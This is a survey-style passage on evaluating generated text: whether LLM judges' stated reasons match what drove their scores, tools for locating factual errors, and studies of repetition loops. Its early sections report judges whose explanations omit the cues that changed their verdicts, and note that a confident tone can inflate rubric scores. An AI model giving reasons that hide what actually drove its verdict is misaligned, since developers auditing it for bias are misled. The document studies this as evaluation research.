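Criterion-guided judging did worse than the plain prompt on both tests. The anchoring values exaggerate the gap because they measure the direction of the changes rather than their size, but the last column supports the same conclusion. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a confident tone raises scores on criteria such as fluency. A rubric can therefore make a judge's reasons more orderly while also making its verdicts easier to manipulate.

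The study covers only small models and one task, and it reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. It also reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same, which is hard to believe. The formula for this change is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so a value of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5. That would make the two explanations almost opposite in meaning, even though they defend the same verdict on the same texts. The other results don't depend on this measure.

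### Whether leaving out a cue makes a reason unfaithful

A short explanation can't list everything that influenced a model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models: when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention the hint. They then asked whether those chains had still affected the answer.

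One of their tests replaced the whole chain with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so those chains had been doing some work. Another test separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer:

direct effect = p(hint, old chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

In these formulas, p is the probability of the hinted answer. The old chain is the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and the new chain is the reasoning it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose p is 0.20 with the old chain and no hint. If adding the hint while keeping the old chain raises p to 0.45, the direct effect is 0.25. If switching to the new chain without the hint raises p to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.20. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above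 zero for all three models on all three tasks, so some of the hint's influence came through reasoning that didn't mention it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for the same question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference for two less obvious kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase with the professor's hint as a sign that single chains are often just incomplete.

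That interpretation is generous, because some increase is inevitable when more chains are sampled. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. A developer who reads one explanation per score still has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of it.

The objection does show that not every omission should be called "unfaithful". A judge that prefers the answer labelled 2025 may write that it is "clearer", and that judgment may have contributed to the verdict. But the developer still can't see that the label prompted the judgment. An incomplete reason can mislead someone checking the judge for bias as much as a false one can.

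Researchers also disagree about what counts as admitting a cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three detectors to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments in 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models for the cases without a keyword match raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 checked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer, not just something the model mentioned, and found them in 69.7%.

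For hints that appealed to a person's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. The detector also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Claude. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same detector. A count of zero mentions, as in *The Silent Judge*, is easier to interpret because there are no borderline cases.

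### Reasons that a reader can check

Many users of a judge don't need to know how it works. A reason that points to a checkable error helps them find faults in a text, whatever produced the reason. If a judge gives a summary a low score and reports that it has "1945" where the source has "1954", an editor can compare the two and correct the date, even if the judge gave the low score because the summary was short.

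This defence applies only to reasons that someone can check and does check. A reason such as "The second answer is clearer" gives an editor nothing to look up, and the judges in the cue tests mostly gave reasons of that kind. The defence also covers only the errors the judge reports, so a list of five genuine errors could still be missing a sixth.

A judge's stated reason can be true even when its comparison is biased. Suppose two summaries each have one wrong date, and the judge prefers whichever summary is longer. It rejects the shorter one, citing its wrong date, and doesn't mention the wrong date in the other. An editor who checks the reason will confirm it, but the reason will mislead a developer choosing between the systems that wrote the summaries, because both summaries have a wrong date.

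Checkable reasons are also not enough for auditing the judge, because true statements about the texts don't show what raises its scores. Without that evidence, a developer who wants to correct this judge might rewrite its instructions about dates, and it would still give long summaries higher scores. Training a generator to earn high scores from it would probably produce longer summaries too, with no improvement in their dates.

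### Correcting the named error

Another way to test a reason is to change the thing it names. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) did this with legal verdicts. It kept the facts of each case, replaced the statute or precedent that supported the verdict with an unrelated one, and tracked the verdict in the model's internal states. Across seven open models, the verdict changed in 0 to 21.7% of cases on one benchmark and in 30 to 76.7% on two sets of court cases. Yet the models named the correct authority in at least two thirds of their answers when told to cite one. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have followed from the facts alone, so they don't all prove that the model didn't use the authority it cited.

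For a judge of generated text, the natural version is a repair test. The developer corrects the error that the judge named, leaves everything else alone, and has the same judge score the new text without seeing its earlier reasons. The result is

gain = score(repaired text) − score(original text)

A judge scored Sam's email about Friday 2 out of 5 and gave slang such as "got a thing" as one reason. Suppose replacing the slang raises the score to 3. The developer should also score the original again, to see how much the score varies by itself, and make a harmless edit elsewhere, such as changing Friday to Thursday. If that edit also adds a point, the slang probably didn't cause the low score.

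A gain of zero doesn't prove that the reason was false. Suppose the judge gives 2 to any email that either contains slang or fails to ask for permission:

| Version of the email | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 |
| Slang replaced | 2 |
| Request added | 2 |
| Both corrected | 4 |

Repairing either fault alone doesn't raise the score, although both faults matter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes the same problem with explanations of denied requests. When several grounds would each justify a refusal, removing one doesn't change the decision, so an explanation can be faithful to the rules but useless to the applicant. For the repair test, the solution is to correct all the named faults together and then restore them one at a time. Putting the slang back into the corrected email lowers the score from 4 to 2, which shows that the slang affects the score.

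The judge may also respond poorly to corrections in general. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model wrote one response designed to satisfy a rubric and another designed to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B, judging each response separately, told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4% and reversed the verdicts in 17.8%. When a judge misses such differences this often, a failed repair test is weak evidence about any particular reason.

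*MQM-APE* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) automates a related test for translation errors. A language model lists the errors in a translation, corrects each one separately, and compares each corrected version with the original translation. It makes each comparison in both orders to offset any bias toward one position. The metric keeps an error only if correcting it improved the translation, then calculates the score from the remaining errors.

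Selectively discarding errors the models had marked raised the share of marked text that people had also marked as wrong. This held for all eight models tested, but the gain was only 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share rose from 9.0% to 10.4%. Most of the discarded errors were minor. Discarding errors at random instead made the scores agree less with human ratings, so the benefit didn't come simply from having fewer errors. The extra steps generated about twice as much text as the original evaluation.

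The same model found the errors, corrected them and approved the corrections, so it could confirm its own mistakes. This is less of a worry because Lu and colleagues got similar results when CometKiwi, a separately trained metric, made the comparisons instead. However, their method tests whether an error is worth correcting, not whether it lowered the judge's original score. To test the latter, a developer still has to run the judge again on the repaired text.

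Even a clear gain in score shows only that the changed passage affected the score. Replacing "got a thing" with "I have a medical appointment" removes slang, but it also makes the email longer and gives the manager a better excuse. If the judge was really objecting to slang, replacing it with "I'm busy" should also raise the score.

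## Finding the causes of factual errors

A developer can look up a disputed fact, so a factual error is easier to confirm than a fault of tone. Finding out why the generator made it is harder. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, illustrate types of error with a short article about vaccines. It reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014, and that scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA to make it. Suppose a summariser turns this into:

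"The FDA, which has its headquarters in Maryland, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. Scientists first had to sequence the virus's DNA."

If a summary gives the wrong approval date, the summariser may have confused two dates in the article, received only part of the article, learned from faulty training examples, or relied on incorrect information stored in the model.

### Testing whether the source entails each sentence

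A summary is consistent with its source if the source supports everything in it. Models trained for natural language inference can test this, but they mostly learned from pairs of single sentences and do badly on whole articles. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, therefore compare every source sentence with every summary sentence:

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

where Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of summary sentences. In their example, the best probabilities for three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The 0.04 shows that the third sentence lacks support. When the model compared the whole source with the whole summary at once, it gave a 0.91 probability of entailment and missed the error.

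A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer. On six datasets it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing gives 50%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries.)

The source sentence that determines the score isn't always the one that reveals the error. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the source "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary "The Knicks beat the Bucks." The first source sentence supports the summary with a probability of 0.03 and the second with 0.08, so the irrelevant sentence about the fans determines the score. The first sentence contradicts the summary with a probability of 0.90, so a developer who wants to show a reason should display that sentence.

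The method would presumably give the first sentence of the Ebola summary a low score, but the score wouldn't distinguish the wrong year from the mention of Maryland, which is true but absent from the article. Laban and colleagues count such additions as inconsistent because earlier research had found that most of what summarisers added was inaccurate. That may be less true of recent models, which contain far more factual knowledge.

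### Comparing answers from the source and the summary

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, check details instead of whole sentences. Their metric, QAGS, picks names and noun phrases from the summary and generates questions about them. A second model then answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary:

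score = (1/K) Σ F1(answer from source, answer from summary)

Here K is the number of questions and F1 measures how many words the two answers share. For "When did the FDA approve the first Ebola vaccine?", the answers would be "2019" and "2014", which score 0. A reader who sees the question and both answers can tell that the error is in the approval date.

Shared words are a crude measure of agreement, though. In one of the paper's examples, the summary calls an attacker "Faisal Khan" instead of "Usman Khan". The wrong name still scores 0.50 because one of the two words matches. In another, "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" both correctly answer where some birds were found, but they score 0 because they share no words.

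Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found that the model's answers from the article were wrong for 32.5% of them. For another 8%, both answers were right but F1 didn't match them. Even so, the metric's correlation with human judgments was 0.55 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap metric. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, the metric's correlation was only 0.17.

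Fabbri and colleagues improved each step. Asking about all noun phrases instead of only names raised accuracy on their validation data from 66.4% to 77.5%. The choice of question-writing model also mattered, but the choice of answering model made little difference. On the six SummaC test sets, their metric reached 77.8%, compared with 75.7% for the best entailment metric. A combination of questions and entailment, tuned on labelled summaries, reached 79.5%, so the two approaches catch partly different errors.

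The improved metric can still reject a true statement. An article about the group Twisted Sister mentioned two concerts, and the summary read "The band will perform two shows." The answering model classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from the article, so the question scored 0.

### Checking one claim at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into short claims that each contain one piece of information, then check each claim against a chosen knowledge source:

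claim precision = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a]

where A is the set of claims, a is one of them, C is the knowledge source, and the bracket counts 1 if C supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The Ebola summary contains about five claims.

| Claim | Does the article support it? | Does an accurate encyclopedia? |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine. | yes | yes |
| It was the first one. | yes | yes |
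| The approval came in 2014. | no | no |
| The FDA has its headquarters in Maryland. | no | yes |
| Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA. | yes | no |

Claim precision is 3/5, or 0.60, in both columns, but the claims that fail are different. Ebola's genes are made of RNA, so the last claim faithfully repeats a mistake in the article. The developer of a summariser would normally use the first column and ignore that mistake, while the developer of a chatbot that answers medical questions would need the second.

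An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Min and colleagues checked biographies by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, against Wikipedia and examined 30 of the unsupported claims. Thirteen were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. Another 7 were missing from pages that should have mentioned them, 5 were subjective, and 3 were annotators' mistakes. One was irrelevant, and in the last case Wikipedia contradicted itself.

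Later work has tested the splitting step. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a comparative study, manually checked 410 claims extracted by a language model. Only one misrepresented the original text, but 13 made no sense without their context. *TriQua* (2026) gives the splitter the user's question and the surrounding text, which helps when an answer is just a name. Splitting too little is also a risk. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that claims with several parts could pass on partial evidence. For example, a checker might accept "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014" when the source article supports everything except the year.

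Splitting a claim well doesn't help much without good evidence. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting led to significant gains when each part of a claim had its own evidence and reliable labels. The gains shrank or became losses when there was only one body of evidence for the whole claim. Some systems search for evidence for each claim separately. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes one called SAFE that looks up each claim on Google.

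Claim precision also rewards saying little, since a summariser that writes one safe sentence scores 1. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, notes that it also gives every claim equal weight. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses both problems by adding recall, the share of relevant facts that the text covers, and weighting those facts by importance. If the vaccine article had six equally important facts and the summary covered three, recall would be 0.50 and the F1 of precision and recall would be 0.55.

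### How well models locate factual errors without a source

The DNA mistake shows why a developer might also want to check the source. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, tested whether language models could do this from memory and context alone. They studied 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and imitated common errors by replacing words in other articles. They then asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words.

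On the artificial errors, the model was right about 78.7% of the words it marked (precision) but found only 38.8% of the errors (recall), for an F1 of 52.0%. On 147 real corrections, F1 fell to 16.9%. The model did best on errors that clashed with the surrounding text and worse on those that required outside knowledge. These figures come from Japanese news and a model without search, so they don't show how well GPT-5.4 would compare a summary with its source.

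People also make different errors from machines. The Nikkei corrections included wrong units, misplaced digits and wrong characters with the right pronunciation. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one error of these kinds among 620 false answers from two collections of language-model errors. A checker tuned on machine errors may therefore overlook mistakes in human-written sources, and a summariser will then repeat them.

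### What the type of error suggests

Pagnoni and colleagues sort factual errors into seven types. The typology doesn't assign causes, so the last column below only suggests where a developer might look first.

| Type | Example based on the vaccine article | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. | how the generator handles verbs and negation |
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. | similar names close together in the source |
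| Circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. | other dates and places in the source |
| Coreference | "They" appears without any earlier mention of scientists. | sentences copied without their context |
| Discourse link | Trials came before the DNA sequencing. | how the generator merges and reorders sentences |
| Out of article | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. | missing passages, training summaries with added facts, memory |
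| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a meaning. | the generator's general quality |

Crowd workers applied these types to 2,250 summaries. Entity and coreference errors were the most common on CNN and Daily Mail articles, while out-of-article and entity errors were the most common on XSum.

XSum's out-of-article errors may come from how the dataset was built. Each summary is the opening sentence of a news article, and its source is the rest of the article. Wang and colleagues noticed that the summaries often contain facts, such as first names, that are missing from the source. A summariser trained on these pairs can learn to add details that the source does not support.

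Error types are less reliable evidence for a single summary. When three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, they agreed only moderately on its error type (a kappa of 0.39). Automatic counts can also be skewed. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) found that three automatic checkers generally did worst on discourse errors, so those errors would look rarer than they are.

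The wrong year in the Ebola summary is a circumstance error, and the article contains another date that the summariser could have confused with the right one. But a summariser that received only the passage about the outbreak could have made the same error.

### Changing what the generator reads

Many generators first retrieve passages from a larger collection, so a developer should check which passages the generator received. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. The answer needn't be correct, so a passage that wrongly dated the approval to 2014 would count as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 test cases as sufficient or insufficient.

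This check narrows down the cause of an error but doesn't settle it. The strongest models in the study still gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, so retrieval wasn't the only problem. They also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, through memory, inference or lucky guesses. An insufficient passage therefore doesn't prove that retrieval caused the error. Retrieved text also made models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it.

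*Doctor-RAG* (2026) looks for the cause of a wrong answer in steps. If the retrieved evidence was sufficient, the system classifies the failure as a reasoning error. If not, it checks the search queries. If at least one query was valid, it attributes the error to the retriever. Otherwise, it attributes the error to the reasoning that produced the queries.

For the Ebola summary, four changes to the input would help to confirm a suspected cause:

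| Change | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add the passage with the approval date, if it was missing | The summary changes to 2019. | failed retrieval |
| Move the outbreak to 2013 and change "five years" to "six" | The summary changes to 2013. | confusion between the two dates |
| Remove the outbreak date | The summary still has 2014. | memory or training |
| Ask for the approval year without the article | The answer is 2014 every time. | a false memory |

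As in the repair test for judges, the developer should also rerun the unchanged input.

Such experiments get harder when a generator searches repeatedly and each search depends on the last. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) altered the evidence at one step, let the system continue, and tested whether different methods could find the altered step. For one question, the system had to find the president of a country that had set up a commission with Indonesia. It had correctly identified the country as East Timor at step 2, but after the researchers replaced "East Timor" in the evidence with "Chris Harrison", it failed to find the president.

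Systems often recovered from altered facts by finding correct information later. They still answered correctly in about 70% of cases when the altered fact came at step 1 or 2, and in 27% when it came at step 3. The table shows how often each method found the altered step in the cases that failed.

| Method | Altered at step 1 (91 failures) | Altered at step 2 (51 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest step whose evidence lacks the right answer | 100% | 0% |
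| Have a language model read the record | 43% | 49% |
| Repair one step and keep the later ones | 88% | 59% |
| Repair one step and rerun the later ones | 92% | 14% |

The first method's perfect score is misleading, because early steps rarely contain the final answer even when nothing is wrong. The last method tests step 1 first. When the fault is at step 2, rerunning everything after step 1 lets the system search for the right evidence again, so it may recover, and the method will then wrongly identify step 1 as the fault. This probably explains the 14%.

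At step 2, the difference between the language model (49%) and keeping the later steps (59%) wasn't statistically significant. All four methods had access to the right answer, which a developer often lacks. Pothuru and colleagues didn't rerun unaltered cases to measure how often the system failed by chance.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A chatbot that answers without a source can be wrong because it never learned a fact or because it failed to use what it had learned. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found that errors of the second kind were common across models and datasets, and that telling the two kinds apart helped to reduce errors. Supplying a source is the obvious remedy for missing knowledge, while better prompting might be enough when the model already has the knowledge.

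Asking a model the same question several times can help identify the cause of an error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew. Answers that vary this much suggest that the model hasn't learned the date, while a consistent wrong answer suggests that it has learned a wrong one. Comparing accuracy across topics can also help. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's claim precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

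A model's stored knowledge can also cause errors when a source is available. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes research in which models relied on whether a statement appeared in their training data instead of on the text they had been given. A summariser that had memorised details of the 2014 outbreak could make the Ebola error this way, even when given the right article.

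### Tracing errors to training examples

If changing the input doesn't remove the error, the training data may be responsible. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, start with a few wrong outputs and have people correct them with minimal changes, such as replacing 2014 with 2019. They make two copies of the generator and train one briefly on the corrected outputs and the other on the wrong ones. Each training example then gets the score

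S = loss under the corrected copy − loss under the wrong copy

Loss measures how improbable the example's output is according to the model. Suppose a training summary also confuses two dates, and its loss is 2.3 under the corrected copy of the model and 1.8 under the wrong copy. Its score is the difference, 0.5. Learning the correction made this example less probable, which suggests the example encourages the error. An unrelated example might have a loss of 1.1 under both copies and score 0. Finally, a classifier learns to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest and searches the rest of the data for similar ones.

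To test the method, Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in XSum. They replaced "England" with "China" in 2,383 training summaries, about 1.2% of the data, and made three similar swaps. Given five wrong outputs for each swap, their method found the planted examples with an average precision of 0.93. A keyword search reached 0.13, and TracIn, an established method that compares gradients, reached 0.03. Without the contrast between right and wrong outputs, the method's result for one swap fell from 0.96 to 0.18.

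Real data have no deliberately planted errors to check the results against, so the team removed the suspect training examples and retrained the generator. The first two columns of results show how many summaries of New York Times articles named a person the article didn't mention.

| Examples removed | 20,000 removed | 50,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contrastive attribution | 11.9% | 5.2% |
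| Chosen by TracIn | 17.2% | 17.9% |

Before any removal, the error rate was 18.1%. TracIn's results serve as a control, showing that removing thousands of examples isn't enough by itself. The improvement came with a small drop in ROUGE, from 44.5 to 42.5, when the contrastive method removed 50,000 examples. A summariser that had simply learned to name fewer people would also have a lower error rate, so a developer should check how many correct names the new summaries contain.

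The method also cut semantic errors from 6.1% to 2.8% on the restaurant descriptions from the E2E competition. Removing every example that handwritten rules had identified as faulty cut them to 1.4%. The remaining errors may have come from faults the rules missed or from causes other than noisy data. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes noisy data and may be less useful for a clean dataset. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that standard training would produce some errors even if the data contained none.

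These experiments used small generators whose training examples were all available. Few developers can retrain a large commercial model or even see its data. Some systems described as tracing errors, such as *HART* (2026), instead link false statements to evidence about the world. That evidence can show that 2014 is wrong, but not which training examples led the model to write it.

Even with full access, a lower error rate doesn't show what caused a particular error. For the Ebola summary, the developer would have to retrain the model without the suspect examples and summarise the same article again. A second model, retrained after removing the same number of random examples, would show whether the date might have changed anyway.

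## Finding the causes of repetition

Repetition is easier to locate than a factual error because a program can find a repeated phrase without a source, a reference or a human reader. Suppose a generator writes "The museum opens at nine. The museum opens at nine. The museum opens at nine." You can see which words are at fault without an attribution method, but you can't tell from the text whether the cause was the decoding, the training or something inside the network.

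### Measuring repetition within a text

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, measure the share of n-grams that are duplicates:

rep-n = 1 − (different n-grams / all n-grams)

The museum text has 15 words and so 12 four-word runs, but only 5 different ones, so rep-4 is 1 − 5/12, or 0.58. Another common measure, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams divided by the total, here 0.42. If the generator had written the sentence ten times, rep-4 would be 1 − 5/47, or 0.89, so these scores are comparable only between texts of similar length.

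Human text also repeats names and set phrases, but only a little. Welleck and colleagues measured a rep-4 of 0.006 for Wikipedia articles. *Neural Text Generation with Artificial Negative Examples* (2020) describes a score that counts only the repeats beyond those in a reference text.

These counts can miss repetition that uses different words. "The museum opens at nine. Visitors can enter from 9 a.m." has a rep-4 of zero. In one of Welleck and colleagues' examples, a model kept writing that a basketball player "was named" to a team, with a new date each time. The text was plainly repetitive, but its rep-4 was only 0.277.

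### Metrics that overlook loops or reward them

If the reference is "The museum opens at nine", the looping text contains all five of its words and gets a perfect single-word ROUGE score. BERTScore has a similar weakness, because all three copies of "museum" can match the same reference word, though their different contexts may lower the score a little.

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged good texts in various ways and checked whether the metrics' scores fell. BARTScore and two measures of perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, failed the repetition test. BERTScore isn't on their list of failures, but a metric could pass even if its score fell only very slightly.

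The failing metrics all score a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. In a related test, He and colleagues took the ten most common four-word sequences in Wikipedia articles and joined them in random order. GPT-2 gave this nonsense a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs. Language models assign high probability to repetitive text, so a metric based on one can share a weakness with the generator it is used to evaluate.

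Some trained metrics do react to repetition. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) repeated the last word of translations two or four times. The reference-free version of COMET was more sensitive to this minor fault than to a completely unrelated translation. Developers should therefore test the metric they plan to use, for example with the checklist by Sai and colleagues, which includes edits that add redundant words, phrases and sentences.

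### Sameness across many texts

A chatbot could write a hundred stories about the same lighthouse keeper without repeating itself within any single story. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a metric scoring one output at a time can't detect this repetition across stories, because each output may be good on its own.

Self-BLEU calculates a BLEU score for each output with all the others as references, so a higher average means less variety. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) report a Self-BLEU of 0.31 for human-written web text and 0.50 for GPT-2 when it always chose the most likely next word. Other measures compare embeddings or count the different opinions expressed, according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026).

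Different models can also repeat the same words. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models from three families on a word-association task that rewards unrelated words. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three families.

The size of this effect is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so the models could evidently produce more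 varied answers than they usually did.

One suspected cause of repetition is the human preference data used to train chatbots. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) cites research that found biases in these data reduce diversity. A developer can check this by sampling many answers to the same prompts from the model before and after that training, then comparing how varied the two sets are.

### Decoding and the training objective

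Holtzman and colleagues examined decoding as a possible cause of loops within a text. They had GPT-2 continue 5,000 web passages and counted a continuation as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| How the model chooses words | Looping texts |
|---|---|
| Greedy: always the likeliest next word | 73.66% |
| Beam search: keeps the 16 likeliest partial texts | 28.94% |
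| Nucleus sampling: random choice among the likeliest words that together have 95% of the probability | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling: random choice among all words | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

The model was the same throughout, so the differences in repetition came from decoding. Pure sampling produced the fewest loops, but its text was often incoherent. The experiment doesn't explain why the model assigned such high probability to loops.

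Welleck and colleagues blamed the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the correct next word but doesn't specifically discourage repeats. They added a penalty for words that had already appeared:

loss = −log p(correct word) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

where c stands for each earlier word that isn't the correct next one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a wrong repeat with a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs only 0.1. The team then also penalised repeated phrases in the model's own output. With greedy decoding, rep-4 fell from 0.442 to 0.058, while perplexity on real text rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

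Greedy decoding therefore doesn't have to produce this much repetition. But a penalty on repeats would probably reduce them whatever caused them, so its success is weaker evidence that the original objective was the cause.

### Repetition that reinforces itself

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a model the same sentence up to 100 times and tracked the probability of each word. After one repetition, over 90% of the words were more probable than the first time. The probabilities kept rising before levelling off, even for strings of random words. They rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, the kind that greedy decoding produces.

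Only 0.02% of the sentences in the model's training collection were consecutive repeats, so it can't have learned this by imitating loops. The team suspects that it learned the shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier.

They then trained the model on artificial loops, aiming to halve a word's probability with each repeat, for example from 0.8 to 0.4. The training reduced rep-4 from 44.2% to 22.0% and the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. Self-reinforcement explains well why a loop continues, but less well why the first repeat occurs.

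### Repetitive training data

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted the text in each of five collections by repetitiveness, split each collection into six parts and trained a small model on every part. More repetitive training text led to more repetitive output. The parts may also have differed in other ways, so the team ran a controlled test. They trained one model with 60% of the repeated phrases hidden from its attention, and another with the same number of random words hidden.

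| Training on Wikipedia articles | rep-2 of the output |
|---|---|
| Standard | 47.1% |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% |
| Human text | 3.6% |

This is strong evidence that learning from repeats contributes to loops. It also made the model worse at predicting real text, where some repetition is useful.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that other remedies work mainly because they penalise repeats in the training data. Their evidence is mixed. ScaleGrad, one such method, penalises all earlier words, and it reduced rep-2 from 47.1% to 12.5%. Limiting the penalty to repeated words gave 17.5%, but limiting it to an equal number of random words still gave 23.0%. The random version achieved about 70% of the full method's reduction, so much of the benefit didn't depend on choosing repeated words.

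Fine-tuning can also introduce loops. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a model that repeated one sentence pattern on all 27 of its synthetic test inputs, but rarely on real ones. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the format of the 3,500 training examples, which the synthetic inputs resembled. The repeated figures mostly matched the source, so a fact checker might have found nothing wrong.

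### Units inside the model

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for the parts of a network that cause repetition loops. They compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens (words or word pieces) before a loop began with its activity in the 30 after, and selected the neurons whose activity increased most. Switching these off from the start of the loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, which was more than switching off random neurons did. Most loops remained, so other parts of the network must be able to sustain them.

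Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, searched for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Strengthening certain features in three models increased repetition, and switching them off reduced it.

Strengthening a unit is the weaker test of whether it causes repetition, since the disturbance itself may make the network loop. Hiraoka and Inui also got many loops by activating random neurons. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that strong interventions meant to change a model's output language caused repetition too, especially in later layers.

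Explanations of repetition based on training data and those based on a model's internal units can both be right. Induction heads are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition neurons often amplify the signals of these heads. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites research that found that the amount of repetition in training text governs whether induction heads form. It also cautions that experiments on training data cover few models, because researchers have to train each one themselves.

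### Loops in current models

Loops became less common as models grew and developers trained them to follow instructions, but looping returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on competition mathematics. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions it was trained on, looped in 4%.

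Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect learning. Suppose the larger model takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A small model that can't tell which of five steps is right will divide the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Restating the fact still has a 30% chance, so greedy decoding will choose it, perhaps over and over. In one case, the researchers gave the small model's text from just before a loop to QwQ-32B, which made progress under greedy decoding. Adding randomness removed most loops, but the small model's solutions remained longer than QwQ-32B's.

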